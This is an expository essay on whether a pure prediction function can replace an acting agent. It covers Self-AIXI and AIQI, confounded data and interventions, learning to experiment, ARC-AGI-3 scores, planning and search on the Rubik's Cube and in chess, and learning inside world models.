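Random actions can be fatal, too. If one of the ten actions is deadly and always available, this agent is certain to take it eventually. The theorem still holds, because it compares the agent's prospects with the best it could do from its current position, and after death no action could improve them. Catt and colleagues had chosen a weaker standard of success for Self-AIXI partly because agents that meet the strongest standards are certain to die.

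Another departure from AIXI is an agent that predicts itself and its surroundings with a single model. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops this extension of Self-AIXI and finds that such agents can settle on different behaviour when they deal with other agents. Suppose two identical copies each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. AIXI treats its action as independent of the other copy's, so it would not cooperate, because it gets more that way whatever the other copy does. A self-predicting agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do, so it cooperates, because it expects 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it doesn't.

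So even a perfect predictor of this kind need not converge to AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents act nearly optimally according to their own beliefs about the world, including themselves. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agents never take. Decision theorists disagree about whether cooperating in the example is a mistake, and better predictions would not settle the dispute.

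### Predicting rewards instead of the world

In their main result, Kim and Lee remove the world model, the part of an agent that predicts how its surroundings will change. Their agent, AIQI, predicts only its own return, the total reward over a certain number of future turns, with later rewards counting for less.

1. For each available action, it gives a probability to every possible return.
2. It calculates the average return for each action.
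3. It usually takes the action with the highest average, and occasionally a random one.
4. Once enough turns have passed to know what an earlier action actually returned, it adds that return to its data.

At the cafés, AIQI could learn that starting at the new café yields about 0.93 over two days, without predicting what either café will serve. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI too comes within any chosen margin of the best possible performance. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, each turn counts for 90% as much as the one before, and the margin is 0.1. For their theorem to apply, AIQI must then choose at most one action in 1,000 at random, predict returns over 66 turns, and distinguish at least 1,000 levels of return.

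The proof assumes that AIQI's possible predictors include the correct one. This again involves self-reference, because the returns depend on AIQI's future actions, which depend on its predictions. Reflective oracles solve this problem too, but the ideal agent still can't be run.

Giving up the world model also has a drawback. Suppose AIQI learns from records of other people's lunches, and these people chose at random on the second day. They averaged 0.70 when they started at the new café and 0.77 when they started at the familiar one. AIQI would learn those averages and choose the familiar café. AIXI could learn from the same records how the cafés behave and work out that someone who chose sensibly on the second day would do better starting at the new one.

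Kim and Lee prove that this is a general weakness. In some environments, AIQI fails to learn good behaviour from another agent's record even though the record makes it possible, whereas AIXI always learns it when any policy can. This matters for the 2011 program because its fixed dataset records what other people did. A function that predicts outcomes can also serve a user with new goals, but a function that predicts only returns has to learn again when the rewards change.

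### What prediction cannot replace

Prediction can replace most of the search over long sequences of actions, but all three agents still need a reward and a step that picks the action with the highest value.

| Agent | What it predicts | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | What it will perceive after each sequence of actions | It searches all sequences up to its horizon |
| Self-AIXI | What it will perceive and what it will do | It compares the actions available now |
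| AIQI | The total reward after each action | It compares the actions available now |

If Self-AIXI had no reward, all its actions would have the same value. If it had a reward but did whatever it predicted it would do, it would never improve. For example, an agent that began by choosing cafés at random would predict that it would keep doing so, and then do it. Its predictions about itself would be perfect, but it would always earn 0.73 over two days, compared with AIXI's 0.93.

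Active inference renames these parts when it describes goals as expectations. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) converts AIXI's values into probabilities by making each action's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Values of 0.93 and 0.80 become probabilities of about 0.53 and 0.47. Choosing the most probable action is then the same as choosing the most valuable one. But this conversion requires calculating the values first, and 0.53 isn't how often the agent will visit the new café, since it always goes there.

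Hayashi and Takahashi also treat Self-AIXI's convergence to AIXI as established. They add a term that pulls the agent's model of itself towards the best policy, but calculating that term exactly would require already knowing the best policy.

Self-AIXI partly supports the third premise, that whoever can predict outcomes can find a way to any achievable goal. A user of the 2011 program could ask how well things would turn out overall after each action available now, taking their own later choices into account. They could then take the best action and ask again, without working out a long plan. The user would supply the goal and compare the answers, which is easy for a person when there are only a few actions.

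But the answers would depend on what the program expected the user to do next. If it expected poor choices later, it might advise against a first step that would have led to success, as with the swimmer who stays on shore. If the user always followed its advice, the program would have to predict its own future answers. The two-line program has a fixed dataset, so it could not correct those predictions by observing the user's results.

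## What watching can and cannot teach about the effects of actions

The user of the 2011 program wants to know what will happen if they take some action. The dataset records what happened when other people took it, often for reasons that the dataset doesn't include. For example, people carry umbrellas when the forecast is bad, so a predictor trained only on data about umbrellas and weather will correctly learn that rain is likely on days when people carry them. But if a farmer asked it during a drought what would happen if they took an umbrella, it would predict that rain was likely, even though taking an umbrella doesn't cause rain.

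### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not of what the expert knew.

The model predicts the expert perfectly well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts the prize with probability 1 and is always right.

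Suppose a user who doesn't know where the prize is asks what will happen if they open box 1. In every record of someone opening box 1, the prize was there, so the model again predicts the prize with probability 1. It makes the same prediction for box 2. Only one box holds a prize, so the two predictions can't both be right, and the user's real chance is 1/2 with either box.

The expert doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose they open the right box only 90% of the time.

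1. The prize is in box 1 half the time, and the expert then opens box 1 on 90% of occasions. This accounts for 0.45 of all records.
2. The prize is in box 2 the other half of the time, and the expert opens box 1 by mistake on 10% of occasions, or 0.05 of all records.
3. Among the records in which the expert opened box 1, the share with a prize is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 0.9.

The model therefore predicts a 90% chance of winning with either box. The real chance is 50%, because the user's choice is unrelated to where the prize is.

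### Confounders and interventions

The position of the prize is a confounder, a hidden factor that influences both the action and its outcome. It determines which box the expert opens and what the expert finds there. When a user picks a box without knowing the position, it no longer affects the choice, only what the user finds.

The do-operator, a notation used by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks this difference. P(prize | a) is the probability of a prize given that someone happened to open box *a*, while P(prize | do(a)) is the probability if someone sets the action from outside, which is an intervention. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain that the first looks only at the cases in which the action occurred, and the second asks what would happen across all cases if someone imposed it. With θ for the position of the prize, the two are:

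P(prize | a) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ | a)

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ)

Only the last factor differs. Using P(θ | a) means treating the choice of box as evidence about where the prize is, which makes sense if an expert chose the box. P(θ) does not depend on the choice, so each position keeps its probability of 1/2, and the answer is 1/2.

In the boxes example, the error makes the user overconfident, but it can also make them choose the wrong action. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 severe and 1,000 mild cases of a disease, and doctors give a drug to 800 of the severe cases but only 200 of the mild ones. Among severe cases, 50% recover with the drug and 40% without it. Among mild cases, 90% recover with it and 80% without it. The drug therefore raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in both groups. But only 580 of the 1,000 patients who took it recovered, compared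 with 720 of the 1,000 who didn't, so a program that saw only treatments and outcomes would predict a 58% chance of recovery with the drug and 72% without it. In fact, 70% of all patients would recover if doctors gave everyone the drug, and 60% would if they gave it to nobody.

### Why good scores hide the error

Log loss cannot score forecasts about actions that nobody takes. Here people do take the action, so log loss can score the forecasts, but it gives the wrong answer a better score. The table compares a model that has learned from the expert with one that always predicts 0.5.

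| Average log loss | Expert always right | Expert right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Learned prediction, on the expert's choices | 0 | 0.33 |
| Always 0.5, on the expert's choices | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Learned prediction, on an uninformed user's choices | Infinite | 1.20 |
| Always 0.5, on an uninformed user's choices | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Training on the expert's records moves the model's prediction away from 0.5, the right answer for the user. Testing the model on new records from the same expert would suggest that the training had worked. The error shows up only when someone without the expert's knowledge acts on the prediction.

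More records of the same kind would not help, because they fit more than one causal story. Suppose there is no expert, and a host waits for someone to choose a box and then puts the prize in it. The records would look the same as the perfect expert's, but a user would now find the prize in whichever box they chose. Ortega and colleagues conclude that nobody can work out the effect of an intervention without knowing which factors cause which. Kaddour and colleagues make the same point with a farm where the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, and both of these make the pavement slippery. A diagram in which slipperiness causes rain can fit the statistics just as well.

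This is a gap in the argument from prediction. Karnofsky's program could predict at least as well as people in every domain, when tested on what people actually did, and still give bad advice about what to do. Making the action a separate input, as the two-line program does, doesn't solve the problem if the dataset consists of other people's choices. AIXI avoids this problem in its own history because it chooses its own actions and doesn't treat them as evidence about the world.

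The error disappears if the data includes the hidden factor. If each record also shows where the prize was, and the user finds out where it is now, observing and intervening give the same prediction. In the hospital example, recording how ill each patient was would be enough, provided nothing else influenced both the treatment and the recovery. Ortega and colleagues expect the difference between observing and intervening to be negligible in many areas where observations are rich enough. A large dataset therefore helps most when it is varied. For example, doctors' notes often include the reason for a treatment, which a table of prescriptions leaves out.

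The data may also contain experiments. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so the severity of the illness cannot influence the decision. A predictor that learned from such trials, and could tell them apart from ordinary records, would predict the effects of the tested drugs well.

### Mistaking one's own choices for evidence

The error can grow when a model acts on its predictions and then learns from the results. Ortega and colleagues show this with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. An expert who knows which machine is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model of this expert then plays by itself, without knowing which machine is best.

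Suppose the model first picks machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should lower the probability that machine 3 is the best from 0.20 to about 0.08. But if the model treats its own choice as the expert's, the choice counts as strong evidence for machine 3, and the probability rises to 0.33. In two of the three runs that Ortega and colleagues show, a model of this kind mostly repeated a wrong choice for twenty rounds. When they treated the model's choices as interventions, so that it learned only from the payouts, it came to favour the best machine in all three runs.

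Language models have a version of this problem because they continue text that they partly wrote themselves. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that announces cheeseburgers, accepts a correction to tacos and then announces cheeseburgers again. The assistant treats its own earlier sentence as evidence about the menu, as if someone who had seen the menu had written it. This matters less in practice when the rest of the text makes the answer clear.

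They also propose a way to correct the error in training, which they call counterfactual teaching. With the boxes, it works like this:

1. The model predicts which box the expert would open.
2. It picks a box itself, using those probabilities.
3. The expert reveals which box they would have opened, and the model gets a log loss for its prediction of that choice.
4. The model predicts what is in the box it picked, opens it and gets a log loss for that prediction too.

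Half of the predictor's own picks reveal a frog, so the probability of a frog it predicts for those picks settles at 1/2. In longer tasks, the expert also shows the predictor what to do after the predictor makes a mistake.

But this needs an expert who is available during training, and the 2011 program has only a fixed dataset. If the model picks box 2 and the record shows the expert opening box 1, the record doesn't show what the model would have found. Another record in which the expert opened box 2 can't replace the missing result, because the prize was probably in a different place that time. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues considered it an open problem in general to learn to act from a fixed set of demonstrations. They thought it would require assumptions about the hidden factors, however large the dataset.

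### Learning to experiment by watching

Records of what people did may not reveal the effect of a particular action, but they can still show how people discover such effects. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues asked whether a system could learn to run successful experiments by reading about earlier ones.

Their simplest test used five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others. The links changed from one episode to the next. An expert first set each variable in turn and watched what happened to the rest, then used the results to push one chosen variable as high as possible. An agent learned only by imitating records of this expert. In those records, D never influenced E, even indirectly, but in the hardest test, changing D was the best way to raise E.

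The agent ran the experiments, found the link and earned nearly the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than those of simple rules such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value so far. In another test with ten variables, it received a list of the five that mattered and learned to experiment only on those, even for combinations it had never seen.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next token. In a text game, one feature (colour, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward, and the model could change an object's features to find out which feature mattered. They gave it four worked examples in which the feature that mattered was always one of the same two. The model could then discover when the third feature mattered instead, but only if the examples included explanations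 or step-by-step reasoning.

These results answer part of an objection from Pearl, who argued that a system that only fits observed data cannot reason about actions and experiments, however well it fits. Lampinen and colleagues reply that the experimental data in a scientific paper is still experimental data for someone who only reads the paper. Much of the text that language models learn from describes interventions, such as clinical trials and software debugging, and explains their outcomes.

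But the tests were small, and every system still had to intervene for itself before it could use a new causal link. Lampinen and colleagues expected that systems which also act during training would usually learn more robust strategies. By 2026, the leading language models had both kinds of training, and some could work out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. A prediction function might contain the same knowledge of how to experiment, but the two-line program could use it only if a user asked the right questions, ran the experiments and added the results to the dataset.

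### Choosing what to learn from

A system that runs its own experiments can also decide which ones are worth running. This is central to Gwern's argument that agents will both predict and act better than tools. Suppose a chemical becomes toxic above some dose between 0 and 100 milligrams, and each test shows without error whether one dose is toxic. Someone who tests 50 first, then 25 or 75, and keeps halving the range will know the threshold to within 0.1 milligrams after ten tests. Picking doses at random would take about 2,000 tests to reach the same precision. Real problems are noisier, and the reduction in tests is often smaller. Gwern cites gains of 50% or more from choosing a good design for experiments that compare several options.

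Records of experts are particularly weak here because experts avoid the worst mistakes. Recordings of good drivers show few cars sliding sideways, so a model trained on them has little basis for predicting what happens when a car slides. Data from people or machines with no skill has the opposite problem. Gwern gives the example of a robot arm that moves at random and may never grip anything, which would leave no successes to learn from. An agent that can act, by contrast, can try its best guess, see how it fails and try something slightly better.

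Gwern's more general argument is that an agent can always behave like a tool. This requires the agent to have enough data to learn when its actions don't help, and to care about a distant enough future for exploration to be worthwhile. The argument also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, so it doesn't follow that the agent engineers manage to train will be better. Gwern acknowledges that agents can be harder to build and need much more computing power to train, and that learning to make these extra choices uses up data.

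Many of the choices on Gwern's list also take place inside the computer. They include which parts of the input to concentrate on, how long to work on a hard question and which of the available examples to train on. Engineers could build all of these into a prediction function without letting it act on the outside world, so they aren't a reason to prefer an agent over a program that prints its answer and stops. The main argument for agents is the need for data that doesn't exist yet.

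Karnofsky had considered this in 2012. His tool takes its existing dataset as fixed, but if more data would help, it can print what to collect and why, and a person can then decide whether to collect it. He also allowed the tool some simple actions that its makers had approved in advance, such as searching Google, and suggested giving it more freedom once human review of its proposals had proved unnecessary.

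This works well for the toxic chemical. A tool could recommend the same ten doses as an agent, and a person could run the tests. If each test takes a day, a few minutes of human review hardly matters, but it would matter for a robot arm that adjusts its grip many times a second. Gwern points out that if people take up half the time in a process, even an infinitely fast computer can only double the speed of that process. A tool with Karnofsky's full freedom to collect data is hard to distinguish from Gwern's agent.

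However, a tool can recommend an experiment only if its predictions leave the result uncertain. A model that has learned from the perfect expert predicts with certainty that box 1 holds the prize, and predicts the same of box 2, so its predictions imply that opening either box would reveal nothing new. Confounded data can therefore hide the need for the experiments that would correct the model. A person who noticed that the two predictions contradict each other might open a box anyway.

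The two-line program cannot recommend experiments at all, since its user has to think of each one.

### Sutton's objection to learning from people

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects to starting from human data. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. An animal or a robot can act and find out whether what it expected was right. Sutton thinks text gives a model no such check, because a continuation is correct only in the sense that somebody wrote it. He also regards having a goal as essential to intelligence, and he denied that predicting the next token is a goal, since it changes nothing in the world.

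Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, had proposed an alternative in their April 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They expected AI systems to learn mostly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measured consequences. A health assistant might learn from a person's heart rate and sleep. Silver and Sutton contrasted this with having people judge an answer in advance, which is like judging a cake by its recipe instead of eating it. A system that learns only what people already approve of cannot discover a better idea that they would reject. One of their examples was AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about 100,000 proofs by people and generated about 100 million more, which software checked for correctness.

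Patel replied after the interview that learning from people and learning from experience are complementary, because a model that has learned a lot from text is a much better starting point for trial and error than one that knows nothing. He also compared next-token prediction to reinforcement learning with extremely short episodes, in which the model makes a guess and immediately gets a score.

Sutton's contrast between what people say and what happens is also too sharp. As Yudkowsky's example of a paper's results section showed, predicting what people write can require predicting what nature will do. But a language model learns about events only through what people chose to do, noticed and thought worth reporting. If researchers leave failed experiments unpublished, a perfect predictor of published papers will predict success more often than experiments actually succeed.

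The 2011 program has no goals either, but that doesn't make its predictions any worse, as long as someone else decides what to find out.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how an unfamiliar world works and what to do there. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small computer games with no instructions and no stated goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make the games unlike existing ones. Later levels combine what the player should have learned in earlier ones. The designers rejected levels that random play would beat more than once in 10,000 attempts.

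The games test four abilities: exploring, modelling how the game works, working out a goal, and planning and carrying out a way to reach it. Only modelling is clearly something a prediction function does. Even modelling depends on exploring, because somebody has to press a key in a new game to learn what it does, however much data there is from other games.

The score depends on how few actions a system needs compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and an AI takes 100, the ratio is 0.1, and squaring it gives a score of 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Extra credit for beating people is limited, and later levels count for more. An AI that uses five times the human number of actions has to stop.

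The foundation recorded 486 members of the public making 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Half of the attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. A game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level, so the foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that most people can solve each one. The baseline for a level leaves out everyone who failed to complete it, so it is a higher standard than the average person's performance.

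In March 2026 the best AI score was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Within six months the leading systems had almost solved the test.

| When | System | Score | How the test handled memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | The model's last reply carried over to the next turn |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | The test discarded its reasoning after each action |
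| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | The model kept notes that it chose to write |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | OpenAI's own system preserved its reasoning |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | A similar system from its provider |

ARC Prize's *Results* also lists scores of 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, both from November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got its perfect score with a "provider adapter", software that lets a model use the memory features its maker designed for it. Tufa Labs won the year's open competition with 72.56%. It had won a preview competition in 2025 with 12.58%, using a network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture.

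Memory made a large difference to the scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official test had been discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. A model that has lost its reason for pressing a key learns much less from what happens next. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes a threefold improvement to keeping that reasoning and summarising older material. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing the 7.8% with the later 99.9%, since the conditions were different. It adds that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter at the lowest reasoning effort, compared with 62.7% without it at the highest. The 62.7% is still a fairer measure of progress since March, because the model itself had to select what to remember.

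ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the system used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It recorded each game's rules, the positions of objects and its unfinished plans in a compact notation of its own. In a separate setup that let it write programs, it built a maze solver, added rules for combat and moving guards, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

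This result is hard to reconcile with the view that language models can predict only what people say. Nobody had described these games to GPT-6 Astra, and it had to revise its expectations when a move had an unexpected effect. But the result also supports Sutton's emphasis on experience, because the system had to act before it could learn the rules. Its training had also included reinforcement learning, so it was not purely passive.

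A user could try to play the game with the 2011 program's help by pressing a key, adding the result to the dataset and asking it what the next key would do. If the prediction function were as good as GPT-6 Astra's model of the game, its answers would soon be excellent. The user would still have to decide which keys to try and guess what counted as winning.

ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is an AGI, since the games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals. They are also deterministic, so a key always has the same effect in the same game state, and pressing it once can be enough to learn what it does there. Testing a drug, by contrast, may take thousands of patients and several years, and the patients can't be returned to their earlier state for another try. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which recorded people thinking aloud as they played, recommends harder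 tests in which familiar assumptions fail and players have to gather evidence over time and recover from mistakes.

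## From predicting outcomes to finding plans

The argument's third premise is that if the dataset contained enough experiments for the prediction function to get the effect of every action right, its user could find a way to reach any achievable goal. With the two-line program, the user still has to think of each action. On 18 May 2011 Karnofsky sent Tallinn a longer program, the planning loop, which was supposed to come up with actions automatically.

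### The planning loop

The code is in the emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn published.

| Code | What it does |
|---|---|
| `utility_function = construct_utility_function(process_user_input());` | Turns the user's request into a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the user wants it |
| `foreach $action in $all_possible_actions {` | Takes the actions one at a time from a fixed list of everything the user could do |
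| `$action_outcome = prediction_function($action,$data);` | Predicts what the action would lead to |
| `$utility = utility_function($action_outcome);` | Scores that outcome |
| `if ($utility > $leading_utility) { … }` | Stores the action and its score if the score is the highest so far |
| `report($leading_action);` | Shows the user the winning action, part by part, with predictions for different times and assumptions |

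Suppose a user wants to get to the airport quickly, and the list contains a train that takes 50 minutes, a taxi that takes 40 and a bus that takes 90. If the utility is minus the number of minutes, the loop stores the train, replaces it with the taxi, rejects the bus and reports the taxi.

Since the function returns probabilities, the loop should score each action by its average utility. A taxi that takes 30 minutes on nine days out of ten and 130 minutes on the tenth still averages 40. But someone with a plane to catch would probably prefer the train, so negative travel time was the wrong utility function.

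### Four unexplained parts

Karnofsky thought the prediction function was the only hard part. Yudkowsky replied in 2012 that the loop has four "magical" parts, by which he meant that nobody had said how they would work:

- understanding what the user wants
- a world model that predicts the consequences of actions
- choosing a good plan without trying every possible one
- explaining the plan to the user

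A prediction function could provide much of the needed understanding of the user. If it predicted how the user would rate each outcome after seeing all of it, those predictions could serve as the scores. It could also predict whether an explanation would leave the user with correct beliefs. But somebody has to write the explanation first, and some plans may have no short explanation. Yudkowsky imagined a planner that reports a DNA sequence whose protein cures cancer. People could not check that the protein would fold as predicted. A user could ask for plans that people can understand, but the loop would then have to find such a plan.

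Choosing plans is the hardest part to reduce to prediction, and the variable `$all_possible_actions` obscures it in the code. Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps, which Karnofsky used as the model for the program, doesn't check every route.

### Perfect predictions of a Rubik's Cube

Yudkowsky's main example was the Rubik's Cube. Each of its six faces can make a quarter, half or three-quarter turn, so there are 18 possible moves, and a simple program can perfectly predict the effect of each. In July 2010, Tomas Rokicki, Herbert Kociemba, Morley Davidson and John Dethridge proved that 20 moves are enough to solve the cube from any position (*God's Number is 20*).

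A planning loop that tried every sequence of 20 moves would have to check 18^20 sequences, or about 1.3 × 10^25. At a billion sequences a second, this would take about 400 million years. Many sequences lead to the same position, but visiting each of the cube's roughly 4.3 × 10^19 positions just once would still take about 1,400 years at the same rate. Better predictions would not help, because the predictions are already perfect.

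Yudkowsky added that nobody can look at a position and work out the minimum number of moves it needs. This was already out of date for single positions, because in 2010 a good desktop computer could find a shortest solution to a random position in about three seconds. He was right that nobody could do this for every position. Even after the four men had used the cube's symmetry to remove most of the duplicates, a desktop computer would have needed about 17,000 years at the fastest rate they gave for finding shortest solutions in bulk.

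They finished their proof by looking for any solution of 20 moves or fewer, which is much easier than finding the shortest. They divided the positions into about 2.2 billion sets, used symmetry to reduce these to 56 million, and solved each set as a whole. The calculation took about 35 years of computer time, but Google completed it in a few weeks by spreading it over many machines.

Yudkowsky also used the cube to argue against copying the human algorithm onto better hardware. In his view, a human brain can't produce a 20-move solution with the planning abilities it was born with. People found such solutions by studying the puzzle's structure and then writing programs that plan in a different way.

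The history mostly supports this. In 1981 Morwen Thistlethwaite proved that 52 moves were enough to solve any position. In 1995 Michael Reid lowered the bound to 29 by analysing a method of Kociemba's that first brings the cube into a smaller family of positions and then solves it from there. *Two-Phase-Algorithm and God's Algorithm* (Kociemba, 2018) reports that the proof for 22 moves, in August 2008, covered 1.28 million sets of positions in 50 years of processor time. Two years later the final proof covered 44 times as many sets with at most three times as much computing, presumably because the programs had improved.

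But people can find such short solutions without a computer. In fewest-moves contests, competitors have an hour to write down a solution. Guinness World Records' *Fewest average moves to complete a 3x3x3 rotating puzzle cube* lists an average of 19.33 moves over three attempts, by Wong Chong Wen in March 2026. At the World Cube Association's *FMC World 2026*, three people tied for first place with an average of exactly 20. Sebastiano Tronto set the single-attempt record of 16 moves in 2019, and three others have since equalled it, according to *Jacob Sherwen Brown ties Fewest Moves World Record single*. Fewer than 3% of positions can be solved in 16 moves or fewer.

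These results contradict what Yudkowsky wrote about human brains, but they support the reason behind it. The methods that ordinary solvers memorise typically take more than 40 moves. Leading competitors do better with techniques that enthusiasts developed over decades, including one that divides the problem much as Kociemba's program does. Human intelligence includes the ability to invent such methods, and a full copy of it on faster hardware could presumably invent them too. In Karnofsky's loop, however, only the prediction function copies the human algorithm, while the part that looks for plans works through a list.

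### Searching without trying everything

Route planners need to try only a few of the possible routes because they can tell early that most are too long. Yudkowsky mentioned a standard method called A* (pronounced "A star"), which works like this:

1. For each partial route, add the distance so far to an estimate of the distance left.
2. Extend the partial route with the lowest total.
3. Stop when the route with the lowest total is complete.

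Suppose a driver can take a northern or a southern road. The northern road reaches a junction after 30 km, and the destination is another 50 km away in a straight line, for a total of 80 km. The southern road reaches a junction after 20 km, with 90 km left in a straight line, for a total of 110 km. The program extends the northern route and finds a 95 km route to the destination. Every route through the southern junction is at least 110 km long, so the program doesn't need to search the roads beyond that junction.

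The result is always the shortest route because a straight line never overestimates the distance left. A faster version multiplies the estimates by, say, 1.5, and finds a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Programs for the cube can get an estimate that is never too high by looking up how many moves the corners alone would need, since solving the whole cube can't take fewer.

Nobody has an estimate like that for curing a disease or winning an election. A planner can still find a good plan for such goals, but as Yudkowsky noted, the plan it finds will depend on how it searches as well as on what the user wants.

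Chess programs use a trained neural network to select a few promising moves in each position and to predict who will win. They look further ahead only from those moves. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking six moves ahead means checking 729 million sequences. If the network selects three moves in each position, only 729 sequences remain.

Searching makes a chess program much stronger even when the network stays the same. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that a network rated 1,658 when it played its preferred move without searching reached 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, which took less than five seconds on a consumer graphics card. The gains shrank as the number of searches grew, and the last tenfold increase added only 137 points.

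A wider search can also do harm when the predictions are imperfect. Suppose a planner scores 1,000 worthless plans, and each score is off by a random error that is typically about 1 point. The highest-scoring plan will then seem to be worth about 3.2 points. Because the planner picks the plan it overrates most, a function whose errors average zero can still be badly wrong about the plan it picks. This risk is much smaller when the user of the two-line program asks about three or four sensible actions than when a loop goes through billions.

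### Moving the planning into the prediction

With the right prediction, a planner would hardly have to search. If a program could look up exactly how many moves each cube position is from being solved, it could check the 18 positions it can reach next, move to one that is a step closer, and repeat. A solution would take at most 360 lookups, compared with 10^25 move sequences.

The number of moves left is a prediction of what would happen if a perfect solver took over. Predicting what a single turn does to the cube is trivial, but predicting this number is very hard because it requires planning. Whether the third premise is true therefore depends on which outcomes the function can predict. Planning is easy if the function can predict how well things would go after each action *with the best possible choices from then on*, but if it can predict only what each action does, most of the planning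 still has to be done.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much planning a neural network can absorb in this way. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish, then the strongest chess program, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They then trained a network to predict these estimates, about 15 billion in all. To play, the network runs Karnofsky's planning loop on a list of about 30 legal moves, predicting the chance of winning after each one and picking the move with the highest, without looking any further ahead.

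The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It can't have done this from memory, because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in its training data. The table compares it with other programs.

| Program | Puzzles solved | Rating in a tournament between programs |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, no search | 95.4% | 2299 |
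| AlphaZero's value network, no search | 82.0% | 1992 |
| AlphaZero with search | 95.6% | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero's value network, no search | 95.9% | 2418 |
| Leela Chess Zero with search | 99.6% | 2858 |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 99.8% | 2711 |

The network came within about 400 Elo points of Stockfish, the program it learned from, but Stockfish had already done the planning. Its estimates took the equivalent of 8,864 days (about 24 years) to compute on a single processor, and a dataset of what people did in the past would not contain those estimates.

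The rating of 2895 should also be treated with care, since the same network scored only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) cites this difference as a warning against relying on one number. In its own experiments, one version of a chess network still solved 83.1% of 10,000 puzzles but lost 933 of 1,000 games against the version it started from. A player that gets most positions right can still lose nearly every game if it blunders in the rest.

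Networks without search have improved since. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level by simply choosing the move it rates highest, although it too learned from games in which the program searched. The strongest engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a different scale from Lichess ratings. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a better network also made the full Leela engine stronger, so prediction and search improve each other.

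Outside games, one could ask the function what a very able planner would write. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that a policy is a kind of prediction of which action comes next. In 2011, a commenter on *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* suggested a similar approach, in which the user places the system in a simulated world where it observes a plot to steal finished designs. Just as the thief is about to hand them over, the user asks the system what it will observe next. The prediction would contain the design, so nobody would have to list any actions.

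Another commenter objected that there are too many possible designs for a mere predictor to produce a good one. The chess results partly answer this, since a network can pick a good move without examining most of the possible games. But a function that correctly predicts what a champion cube solver will write after an hour's work has to do something equivalent to that work. It can learn part of how to do this from examples of good planning and may have to calculate the rest. There are no examples of a machine that nobody has built, and the document the thief is most likely to be holding may be a convincing fake.

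### Practising inside a predicted world

A system can use its predictions to practise instead of searching for a plan each time. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that practised this way and learned to play the video game Minecraft from recordings alone. Its goal was to mine a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, because they first have to gather wood and make better and better tools.

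1. They trained a world model on 2,541 hours of people's play, so that it could predict the next video frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. They trained the agent to imitate the players on 20 tasks, such as mining iron, and to predict the reward for completing each one.
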